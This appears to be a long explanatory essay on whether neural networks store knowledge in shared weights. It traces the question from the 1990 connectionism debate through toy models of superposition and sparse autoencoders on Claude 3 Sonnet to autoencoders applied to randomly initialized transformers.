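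Bogdan describes folk psychology as a social practice of sharing and using information about other people, not an early theory of the mind, and says it has no commitment to any particular architecture. Clark later wrote that folk psychology need not treat beliefs as straightforward causes. In his review of Clark's book, Stich objected that philosophers, himself included, had been deciding what ordinary people think without studying them. Psychologists who studied people's intuitive physics had found it surprising, and he saw no reason to expect folk psychology to be easier to guess.

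By then Stich had also lost confidence in the step from a false theory to the non-existence of beliefs. That step requires an account of when the words of a failed theory refer to nothing. In his 1991 reply to Clark, he argued that such accounts rest on people's intuitions about reference, which don't settle the question when the theory is badly mistaken. The claim that there are no beliefs may then be neither true nor false. The philosopher William Lycan had suggested that "belief" might name some real inner state that common sense describes badly. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had rejected this suggestion in their 1990 paper, and Stich now called the rejection a mistake.

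### Checking the claim against the input codes

These doubts about folk psychology do not affect the claim that the propositions in the two networks are inseparable. Ramsey and colleagues list every proposition's input code, so anyone can check part of that claim by arithmetic.

The code for *eggs* is 11001000. The codes for the other seven properties all begin with two zeros, so the ninth and tenth input units are active only for *Fish have eggs*. A weight from an inactive unit adds nothing to a hidden unit's total, and ordinary back-propagation does not change the weight. The eight weights from these two units therefore do not affect Network A's sixteen answers, and in Network B they affect only the added proposition. This contradicts the paper's statement that any particular weight will help to encode many propositions.

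One can even add the seventeenth proposition to Network A by hand. The code for *eggs* activates input units 9, 10 and 13, and the code for *fins* activates units 13 and 14. The edit gives each weight from unit 9 the value of the corresponding weight from unit 14 and sets the weights from unit 10 to zero. Every hidden unit then receives the same total for *Fish have eggs* as for *Fish have fins*, so the output is above 0.9, and the answers to the other sixteen propositions are unchanged. Like Henry's forgetting about the keys, the edit changes one proposition alone, and putting the eight old weights back restores the network's previous answer.

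The method works because *eggs* uses two input units that no other property uses. No input unit is used only for *Cats have fins*, so changing that answer alone would require a coordinated change in weights that also affect the answers to other propositions. The codes alone are not enough to determine whether such a change exists.

The many differences between Networks A and B are weak evidence for holism too. Back-propagation normally starts from random weights, so two networks that learn the same sixteen propositions will usually end up with different weights. The paper doesn't compare such a pair, so we can't tell how much of the difference between A and B is due to the added proposition.

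It is also unclear whether Network A stores sixteen separate items in any sense. The codes for *fur*, *paws* and *legs* contain four ones and the code for *fleas* contains six, while *scales*, *fins* and *gills* have two each. One rule therefore gives all sixteen answers. The answer is "true" for dogs and cats if the property code has at least four ones, and for fish if it has fewer. Two hidden units are enough to implement this rule. One turns on for each of the two "true" cases, and the output turns on if either unit does.

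The rule also gives the right answers about cats' legs and cats' scales, and about fish eggs, whose code has three ones. Other solutions would give the same answers, so we can't tell from them whether Network A learned this rule. If it did, its propositions would be hard to separate because they all follow from one regularity, not because sixteen memories are blended in the same weights. The answer to C followed from two others in a similar way in the six-weight network.

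Network A has more than enough parameters to store the sixteen propositions. Sixteen answers of true or false amount to at most 16 bits, and the network has 73 adjustable numbers. That count is a little generous, since eight of the weights are unused and many of the input units always switch on and off together, but the answers still depend on 29 independent quantities. Some sharing of weights was inevitable only because Ramsey and colleagues gave the network four hidden units, so every answer has to pass through the same four output weights. With sixteen hidden units, each could respond to a single proposition and have its own output weight. Such a network would have 289 parameters, and one could remove any proposition by deleting one hidden unit.

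## Five features in two dimensions: the toy model of superposition

The sixteen answers of Network A shared weights because they all had to pass through four hidden units. The modern claim about superposition also comes from experiments with a narrow hidden layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress many features into a few hidden units and recover them at the output. These features share hidden units, but each has its own weights.

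### The model

The input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. In an image classifier, a feature might be the presence of a floppy ear. The experimenters generate the inputs themselves, so they know what the features are. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The hidden layer has *m* units, fewer than *n*, and the network computes

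*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction that feature *i* adds to the hidden vector *h*. *W*ᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, so the model uses the same numbers to write a feature into the hidden layer and to read it out. The list *b* holds one bias for each output, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with each feature's error weighted by the importance the experimenters assigned to that feature.

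Elhage and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden units on five features of unequal importance. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 percent of the time, it represented four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90 percent, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. In a slightly larger experiment, a version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had hidden units.

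### Why sparsity makes sharing pay

The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. Let the weights be 1 and −1, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and let the biases be zero. If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, the two outputs are 0.8 and −0.8 before ReLU. ReLU changes −0.8 to 0, so both outputs are correct. If both features are active, with values 0.8 and 0.3, *h* is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, both wrong.

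The alternative is to use the hidden unit only for the first feature and always output the average value of the second. Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the probability that a feature is active, and suppose both features are equally important. The opposite pair makes errors only when both features are active, and its expected squared error is *p*²/3. The alternative's is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. The opposite pair has the lower error whenever *p* is below 4/7. When each feature is active a tenth of the time, the error is 0.003 for the opposite pair and 0.031 for the alternative.

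The saving depends on ReLU. A linear network would output −0.8 for the inactive feature, which is as large an error as +0.8. Elhage and colleagues show that in a linear network the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of representing extra features. With ReLU, negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is active, and a negative bias can also remove small positive interference.

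Elhage and colleagues compared a few fixed layouts and found that the best one changes abruptly as sparsity and importance vary, which they call a phase change. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases. He found that part of the change is gradual. He also found that another layout, in which both features have weights of about 0.71 with the same sign, is best when sparsity is low and both features are important.

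### The pentagon by hand

Five equally important features, each active 5 percent of the time, give a regular pentagon. About 2 percent of inputs then contain two or more active features. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.309, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.809. If each direction has a squared length of 1.447, the weights are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
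|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To hidden unit 1 | 1.203 | 0.372 | −0.973 | −0.973 | 0.372 |
| To hidden unit 2 | 0 | 1.144 | 0.707 | −0.707 | −1.144 |

Let every bias be −0.447. When feature 1 alone is active with value 1, its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its neighbours, features 2 and 5, receive 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two receive a negative total, which ReLU turns into zero. Recovery is exact, but it fails for other inputs:

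| Active features | Hidden vector | Outputs 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with value 1 | (1.203, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, with value 0.5 | (0.601, 0) | 0.276, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2, each with value 1 | (1.575, 1.144) | 1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3, each with value 1 | (0.230, 0.707) | 0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0 |

The bias that removes interference also shrinks weak signals, and any value below 0.309 disappears. Two neighbouring features strengthen each other too much. In the last row, both active features vanish and feature 2, which is inactive, appears in their place. A better readout could not fix this, because feature 2 alone, with value 0.618, produces the same hidden vector. Someone who assumes that as few features as possible are active will choose feature 2, which is usually right when features are sparse but is wrong here.

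These weights make recovery exact at value 1, whereas training reduces the average error over all values. For a single active feature, a squared length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.2 would lower the average squared error from 0.032 to 0.018. (Elhage and colleagues give the length of each direction as 1/(1 − *b*), but exact recovery at value 1 requires the squared length to be 1 − *b*.)

A single training run does not reliably produce the pentagon, so Elhage and colleagues had to train each two-dimensional model several times and keep the one with the lowest error. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a safety research group, reproduced the basic results, so there is little doubt that small networks can learn to pack features. Elhage and colleagues thought that packing would probably carry over to real networks, but they were much less sure about the geometric shapes.

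### Two weights for each feature

*W* has ten entries, two for each feature. Setting the two entries for feature 3 to zero removes that feature. Its output is then always zero because its bias is negative, and the other four outputs are unchanged for every input without feature 3. This also removes some errors, such as the false 0.447 that features 2 and 4 together produced at output 3. Outputs may also improve for inputs that combine feature 3 with another feature. For example, features 1 and 3 together now give 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the network recovers feature 1, which it previously lost.

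The pentagon therefore has feature superposition without superposed storage. The reverse was true of the linear associator, whose three items shared every weight but had keys at right angles, so neither kind of sharing implies the other.

The toy model can also be described as two associative memories. The first encodes the input, with the five input units as keys and the pentagon's directions as values. The second decodes it, with those directions as keys. The input units do not overlap, but the directions do, so the second memory has crosstalk of the kind Kohonen described. The biases and ReLU remove this crosstalk when only one feature is active. A purely linear memory could not produce independent outputs for five keys in two dimensions.

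### When later weights read the packed features

The weights stay separate because the input and output layers both have one unit for each feature. Most layers inside a large network aren't arranged this way. Suppose another unit takes input from the pentagon's hidden layer through weights 0.831 and 0. Before any bias or ReLU, its total is 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for features 2 and 5, and −0.809 for features 3 and 4. Raising the second weight to 0.1 changes the totals for every feature except feature 1.

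No two directions of the pentagon lie on the same line, so any change to these two weights alters the totals for at least four features. The strongest of the three claims about weights, that no adjustment can change one item alone, is therefore true of this unit's totals. A threshold could hide some of the changes, as it does in the toy model's readout. But the two weights are still used for all five features, so feature superposition in one layer leads to shared weights in the next once a unit there has to respond to several of the features.

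Elhage and colleagues also studied computation in superposition by training networks to output the absolute value of each feature. ReLU networks can do this exactly with two hidden units per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. With only 40 hidden units for 100 features, the networks learned useful approximations when the features were sparse enough, and many hidden units served several features. In one arrangement, a unit receives two features with weights 2 and −½ and sends its activation to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. The first feature then interferes heavily with the second, but the second interferes little with the first, and another unit suppresses most of the heavy interference.

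The features in this network share hidden units, but each still has its own input and output unit, so each weight from an input unit belongs to one feature. When superposed features pass from one hidden layer to another, they share the weights between the layers too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss this "weight superposition" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They consider it a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining its circuits in general.

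### Olah's two strategies and Smolensky's sums

Elhage and colleagues say that the idea of packing features was not new, and claim only to have demonstrated it directly. The earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they knew of was work by Arora and colleagues on words with several meanings, where a word's vector may be the sum of one vector for each meaning. They also mention work by Cheung and colleagues on whether one set of parameters can represent several independent models. That question is close to the connectionists' claim about weights, but Elhage and colleagues suggest treating it as superposition of highly correlated features.

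Olah returned to the history in his 2023 note, which distinguishes composition from superposition. His examples of coloured shapes come from Thorpe (1989), who placed such codes on a scale from local to distributed. Counting the possible activity patterns shows why composition and superposition compete. With *m* neurons that are either on or off, there are 2^*m* patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2^*n* patterns, so *m* neurons can represent at most *m* such features. If only one item is ever present at a time, each of the 2^*m* patterns can represent a different item.

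Thorpe's intermediate code mixes the strategies. Two active neurons represent green and another two represent square. Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still occur with any shape. Olah, who considers only activity patterns, writes that he may have missed earlier work on the distinction and asks readers for references.

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky replied to the charge that connectionist networks could not represent structured objects such as sentences. He represents several propositions at once by adding their activity patterns, a method he calls superposition and describes as traditional in connectionism. The toy model's hidden vector is the same kind of sum, with each direction multiplied by its feature's value.

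Smolensky also pointed out that if the pattern for *a* plus the pattern for *b* equals the pattern for *c* plus the pattern for *d*, nobody can tell the two combinations apart. Linearly independent patterns, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, rule this out, but *n* such patterns need at least *n* units. The pentagon's five directions are not linearly independent, which is why features 1 and 3 together look like feature 2 alone. Elhage and colleagues' formal test for superposition, that *W*ᵀ*W* has no inverse, is met exactly when the directions are not linearly independent. A network that has dropped a feature also meets the test, because that feature's column in *W* is zero, so the test must be restricted to the features that the network represents.

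Smolensky went beyond this limit when representing structured objects. He described the string *aba* as three pairs of a letter and its position. For each pair he took the outer product of the letter's vector and the position's vector, then added the three results. If the position vectors are not at right angles, recall suffers from crosstalk. With random *N*-dimensional position vectors, the scheme can name any number of positions but fill only a limited number at once. Smolensky estimated that the number of pairs at which the expected interference equals the signal grows with the square root of *N*. His formula gives about 40 pairs for 1,000 dimensions, which is a cautious figure because errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

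Smolensky's work is a clear precedent for the modern claim, since he used more directions than dimensions and limited how many could be present together. But he chose the vectors himself, whereas Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such an arrangement. He also addressed how to record which colour belongs to which shape when a red triangle and a blue square appear together, a problem they set aside. *Relational Composition* (2024) argued that older work on compositional vectors may offer interpretability researchers important clues to such problems.

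Smolensky's sum of outer products is also the linear associator's *M*. He points out that building the sum in the activities of a set of units is formally identical to storing the pairs in connections with the product rule. As activities, the numbers represent one structure for as long as they last, whereas as weights they are a lasting memory that returns a letter when given its position. Because one equation describes both senses of superposition, a reader cannot tell from the mathematics alone which one a writer means.

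### Packing whole training examples

Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on unlimited fresh inputs. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same model on a fixed set of *T* examples. Each of the 10,000 features was active with probability 1 in 1,000, so a typical example had about ten active ones. They scaled every example to length 1 and used only two hidden units in their main experiment.

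With few examples, the columns of *W* formed a confusing scatter, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with *T* corners. The network had packed whole examples instead of features. From about 5,000 examples, it packed five of the features into a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Between these extremes the results were messy, and the error on new inputs rose before it fell. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, reproduced the overall pattern, but in his runs the network switched to packing features at about 20,000 examples. By varying the sparsity, he found that the switch happened once each feature had appeared roughly ten times. When he repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network packed that example together with four ordinary features.

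The weights that produce the polygon may be a lasting memory, but the polygon itself is not, since a corner appears only when the network receives the corresponding example. The pentagon's arithmetic suggests one set of weights for five examples that have no features in common. *W* is the sum of five outer products, each joining a corner of the pentagon to one example, and each feature has a bias of −0.447 times its value in its example. The network then returns every example exactly. If it receives a fragment that carries 90 percent of an example's squared length, it returns every feature of that example at 86 percent of its proper value, including the features missing from the fragment. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues used the word "memory" for this ability to fill in a pattern from a part of it.

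They also said that each connection helps to store many patterns, and here the resemblance is weaker. In this solution, a weight serves several examples only if its feature occurs in several. With five examples, about 50 of the 10,000 features occur at all, and the chance that even one of them occurs in more than one example is only about one in ten. The network's memories therefore share two hidden units but almost no weights, and setting the weights of an example's features to zero deletes that example. Sharing increases with the number of examples. Among the features that occur at all, about 5 percent occur in more than one example when there are 100 examples, and about 31 percent when there are 700, which is roughly where the regular polygons of Henighan and colleagues began to break down.

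## Dictionary learning on Claude 3 Sonnet and the claim it tests

Elhage and colleagues knew every feature in their toy models, but researchers have to infer a trained language model's features from its activations, usually by sparse dictionary learning. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that Anthropic had released that March, and extracted millions of features.

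### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input is an activation vector *x* from the model under study. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, multiplies *x* by a matrix of weights, adds biases and applies ReLU. The result is a long list of feature activations *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them negative. In the second half, the decoder, each feature has a direction *dᵢ*, which is a vector with as many entries as *x*. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results, together with a constant vector *b*:

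*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average, over many activation vectors, of this loss:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The squared difference is the reconstruction error, the rest is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

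A sparse autoencoder reverses the order of the toy model's steps, expanding a short vector into a long list of features and then recovering the vector. The pentagon's readout could serve as the encoder and its five directions as the decoder. When feature 1 has value 1, the hidden vector is (1.203, 0). The encoder would turn this vector into the feature activations 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the decoder would turn those back into exactly (1.203, 0).

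But the loss does not always favour the features that produced a vector. Features 1 and 3 together, each with value 1, give the hidden vector (0.230, 0.707). With λ = 0.1 and *b* = 0, four ways of encoding it compare as follows:

| Active features in the code | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3, each at 1 | 0 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| 2 at 0.618 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
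| 2 at 0.576 | 0.003 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| None | 0.553 | 0 | 0.553 |

The true code has more than three times the loss of the best code, which uses a feature that was not active. The best code also sets that feature slightly too low, because doing so reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. This effect is called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harms the performance of their autoencoders.

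*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to decades of earlier research on sparse coding. Some of that research modelled biological neurons as the sparse factors behind natural images, whereas in interpretability the neurons' activity is the data and the features are the factors. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the two-part loss as the standard objective for language model activations.

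### Three dictionaries and one feature

Claude 3 Sonnet processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it carries a vector, the residual stream, through its layers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Templeton and colleagues took the residual stream halfway through the model. They expected to find abstract features there, and the residual stream is smaller than the model's other internal layers, which made training cheaper. They trained three autoencoders:

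| Features in the dictionary | Never active in a sample of 10 million tokens | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, an average token activated fewer than 300 features, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations. The dictionaries may therefore leave up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained.

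One feature in the smallest dictionary was active almost continuously on a Python function in which the variable *right* was misspelled as *rihgt*. The feature also responded to the same bug in C and Scheme, to division by zero, and to function calls with invalid input. It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

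These examples show when the feature is active but not whether it affects what the model does. To test this, Templeton and colleagues held the feature at chosen values while the model ran, which they call steering. When they gave the model correct code and held the feature at three times its highest observed activation, the model printed an invented error message. When they gave it faulty code and held the feature at minus five times that value, it printed the result the code would have produced without the bug. When they also added another line marker to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function correctly, but this last effect depended on details of the prompt.

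The features differ from the model's individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random set of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 percent of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The features were also easier to describe than neurons, on average. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote the descriptions and then used them to predict when each feature or neuron would be active.

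### Missing features and features that do not return

When Templeton and colleagues published these results in 2024, they thought their list of features might be orders of magnitude short of complete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. The more often a concept occurred in text, the more likely it was to have its own feature. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model took.

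Several broader features can together pick out a concept, so a dictionary with no feature for that concept may still capture the information. A larger dictionary can add new features and also split existing ones. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the next and eleven in the largest, so the number of features about San Francisco depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers choose.

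In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) later tested whether training the same autoencoder twice gives the same features. They changed only the random seed used to start training, and counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a close match in the other autoencoder. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two autoencoders with 32,768 features shared 42 percent of them. With nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, only 30 percent were shared. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a single run misses features that a researcher would want to know about.

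Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them (stable features) or in hardly any (unstable features). Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of spelling or punctuation. Although they rarely reappeared individually, as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run. This suggests that the autoencoders had divided the same region into different sets of directions, much as the linear associator's matrix *M* could be split into many different sets of outer products.

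None of these percentages applies directly to the Sonnet dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, which suggests a low figure for one with 34 million features. But they also found more overlap with the ReLU and sparsity penalty that Templeton and colleagues used than with TopK, a newer design that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports substantial instability in standard autoencoders and attributes it partly to the encoder and decoder being free to vary independently, but finds that a change in training makes the dictionaries agree much better. Agreement between runs would show that the learned features no longer depend on the seed, but whether they describe the model would still depend on what the loss measures.

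### What the loss contains

The loss depends on the autoencoder's encoder and decoder and on activation vectors from the model, so Sonnet's weights matter only through the activations they produce on the chosen text. Two models that produce the same activations at this layer therefore give the autoencoder the same training problem. With the same seed and order of examples, training produces the same dictionary, however much the models' weights differ.

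Such models are easy to construct. For a given text, the layers after the middle layer do not affect its activations. If one deleted the second half of Sonnet, the remaining model could not generate text, but dictionary learning on the middle layer would still produce the same dictionary.

The activations constrain the weights before the layer more tightly, but they do not fully determine those weights either. In the linear associator, the vector ½(1, −1, −1, 1) is at right angles to the three original keys. Adding the outer product of the value (1, 1) and this vector to *M* changes all eight weights by 0.5 and stores another item. The outputs for the first three keys stay the same, so a dictionary learned from those outputs would not represent the new item.

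Giving the autoencoder a memory's outputs for every possible input would still not reveal how the memory stores its items. A linear network can give the same output as *M* for every input but store the items differently. It has four inputs, two outputs and one hidden unit for each of the three items. The weights into a hidden unit are the item's key, and the weights out of it are the item's value. *M* stores the items in eight weights that they all share, whereas this network gives each item six weights of its own. A dictionary for the output layer would be the same for both, so telling them apart requires examining what lies between input and output.

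One model can also yield different dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept's frequency in the text largely determined whether the dictionary had a feature for it, so different text would probably have produced different features from the same weights. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, report in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that the features they find depend heavily on the data used to train the autoencoder.

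### What a good reconstruction supports

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the hypothesis behind the method, that activations can be approximated by sparse combinations of directions from an overcomplete dictionary (one with more directions than the space has dimensions). The Sonnet results support this claim about activations. Fewer than 300 directions out of millions captured most of the variance at a typical token, and many of the directions had a recognizable meaning.

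They support feature superposition less directly. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of directions in advance, so having more directions than dimensions is not a finding. Nor does a good sparse reconstruction show that the layer represents that many separate features. For example, a layer of two units might represent the angle of a dial as a point on a circle. A dictionary of 100 evenly spaced directions could reconstruct every point with a single active direction and capture at least 99.9 percent of the variance, but the layer would still represent only the angle, in two dimensions. Templeton and colleagues consider something like this quite plausible in real models, where a feature might be a curved surface of several dimensions instead of a single direction.

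A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the model uses the directions in the dictionary. The Apollo researchers distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in a layer's activity, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Their simplest example has four objects, a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. The later layers respond to colour and shape independently, which Olah calls composition. If each colour and each shape has a direction of length 1, and colours are at right angles to shapes, then a blue square has length 1.41. An autoencoder can reconstruct it from *blue* and *square*, with a penalty of 2λ, or from one feature for *blue square*, with a penalty of 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower with four features for whole objects, although the later layers use colour and shape separately.

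In another of their examples, a layer of ten hidden units approximates *x*², and the output weights read the result from a single direction. The other nine dimensions of the layer's activity have no effect on the output. An autoencoder that receives only the ten activations gets no information about which direction matters, because that depends on the output weights.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a feature can have a good description without the network using it. They also report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting positions score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a similar problem for models with random weights. To show that the model uses a feature, one has to change the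 feature and observe the effect on the model's behaviour.

### What steering shows

Steering is an experiment of this kind. Templeton and colleagues first split the activation vector into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. At every token, they then set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value *c*, left the error unchanged, and let the later layers continue from the altered vector. This adds (*c* − *fᵢ*)*dᵢ* to the residual stream. If the output changes, it is because the later weights respond to the direction *dᵢ*. Steering therefore provides evidence about the weights, unlike the loss, since removing the second half of Sonnet would leave the dictionary the same but eliminate any response to steering.

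The evidence is limited even as an account of how the model normally works. To get interesting results, Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond the range they had observed. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. At around a hundred times a feature's maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as endless repetition of one token. Responses to such extreme values may be weak evidence of what a feature does at ordinary strength. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* adds that an intervention can have the intended effect and still mislead about the mechanism, because it may work by activating a pathway that is otherwise dormant.

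Setting an active feature to zero avoids the extreme values. Templeton and colleagues did this on a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features with the largest effect on the answer, Sacramento, were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for California and Los Angeles had little effect, as expected. This is good evidence that the model used those directions as intermediate steps. But Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps at that layer. The experiment also confirms that a feature's presence is a poor guide to its use, since only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect.

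None of this shows how the weights store the knowledge that produces the response. Adding the second key to the linear associator's input adds the second value to its output, so the steering succeeds. The network with separate weights for each item responds exactly as the associator does to that key and every other direction, so this kind of experiment cannot distinguish shared weights from separate ones. A response to a direction also doesn't mean that the memory has stored an item for it, since *M* responded to the fourth key before it held a value for that key.

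Setting a feature to zero also doesn't delete what the model knows. Holding the California feature at zero leaves Sonnet's weights unchanged, and the normal answer returns when the researcher releases the feature. Similarly, if an experimenter never presents the second key to *M*, they don't get the second value, but item 2 is still stored. To test whether the item is separable, the experimenter has to change the weights so that it disappears and then check the other items.

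### The case for a wider reading

One could still argue that the results reveal how Sonnet's knowledge is organized, because the model's own weights produce the activations and nobody told the autoencoder to look for errors in code. It found a direction that responds to such errors in three programming languages, which means that the earlier layers compute something that tracks them. The same direction affects whether the model goes on to report errors or ignore them, so the later layers seem to use it too.

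Not every direction related to a concept would have worked, either. In seven cases where steering had succeeded, Templeton and colleagues tried a different direction, computed by subtracting the average activations on a few examples without the concept from the average on a few with it. In most cases this did not change the model's behaviour as expected. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) takes the causal effects of such features as a sign that they "capture genuine computational structure". If so, the model's knowledge might consist of connections among its features, such as one from Los Angeles to California, and researchers could hope to find and remove a single connection.

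Much of this argument is sound. The experiments are evidence about some of what Sonnet's weights do, and for features such as the one for code errors, it would be unreasonable to insist that the autoencoder had found only a pattern in the text. But it doesn't follow from features being distinct in the activations that the knowledge connecting them is separable in the weights. If the residual stream represents more features than it has dimensions, a unit that takes input from it is like the unit connected to the pentagon, whose two weights had to serve all five features. Stronger evidence for feature superposition therefore gives us more reason to expect that features share the weights through which they affect later units.

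Templeton and colleagues write that they are increasingly concerned that interference from "weight superposition" may be a major obstacle to understanding how features work together. But shared weights do not prove weight-level holism, as the linear associator illustrates. The dictionary's success is compatible with weight-level holism and with its absence, and choosing between them would require examining the weights that connect the features.

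Some newer methods take more of the model into account. End-to-end sparse autoencoders learn features that preserve the model's final output, so the later weights influence their dictionaries. Transcoders learn to reproduce the output of part of a layer from its input, so their features depend on what that part computes, though not on any later layer. The Apollo researchers recommend using this kind of information, but they doubt that any of the methods public at the time dealt with all of their examples. Both methods also depend only on what a model or one of its parts does, and *M* and the network with separate weights do exactly the same thing, so a transcoder for one would work equally well for the other. Shi and colleagues place methods that split the trained weights into components in a separate family, parameter decomposition, and only those methods address separability directly.

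## The same method applied to networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing from text. If a sparse autoencoder scores as well on that network's activations as on a trained model's, the score alone is not evidence of how the trained model stores what it learned. Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison made this comparison in January 2025 in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They published a version in 2026 under a narrower title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

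### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model. The versions differ in the weights of the layers and in the embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the first layer:

| Version | Layer weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
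| Fully randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random in the same way |
| Embeddings kept | Random in the same way | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | Trained | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

The version with trained embeddings still contains something learned, so the fully randomized and step-0 versions give the cleaner test.

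For each version, they trained autoencoders on the residual stream at several layers. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions and kept the 32 largest activations for each token. They then sampled 100 features per autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the marks on tokens in a set of passages were in the right places. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

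The scores for the trained and randomized networks were much closer to each other than to the control's. Heap and colleagues show the overall results as curves but also list scores for a few randomly chosen features of the largest model. The averages below come from two of these features in each of layers 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. The last two columns give the entropy of a feature's activity over tokens, which is low if the feature responds to a single token and high if it responds to many.

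| Version | Score, all five layers | Entropy, layers 0 and 4 | Entropy, layers 12 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Ten features per version are too few to measure the gap between 0.92 and 0.83, but their results follow the pattern of the full curves. Descriptions work nearly as well for the random network as for the trained one, although entropy rises with depth only in the trained network.

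The randomized networks are also closer to the trained network than to the control on measures of reconstruction, such as the share of variance explained. Another common measure is how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. This measure is not useful here because a random network predicts text badly with or without the autoencoder.

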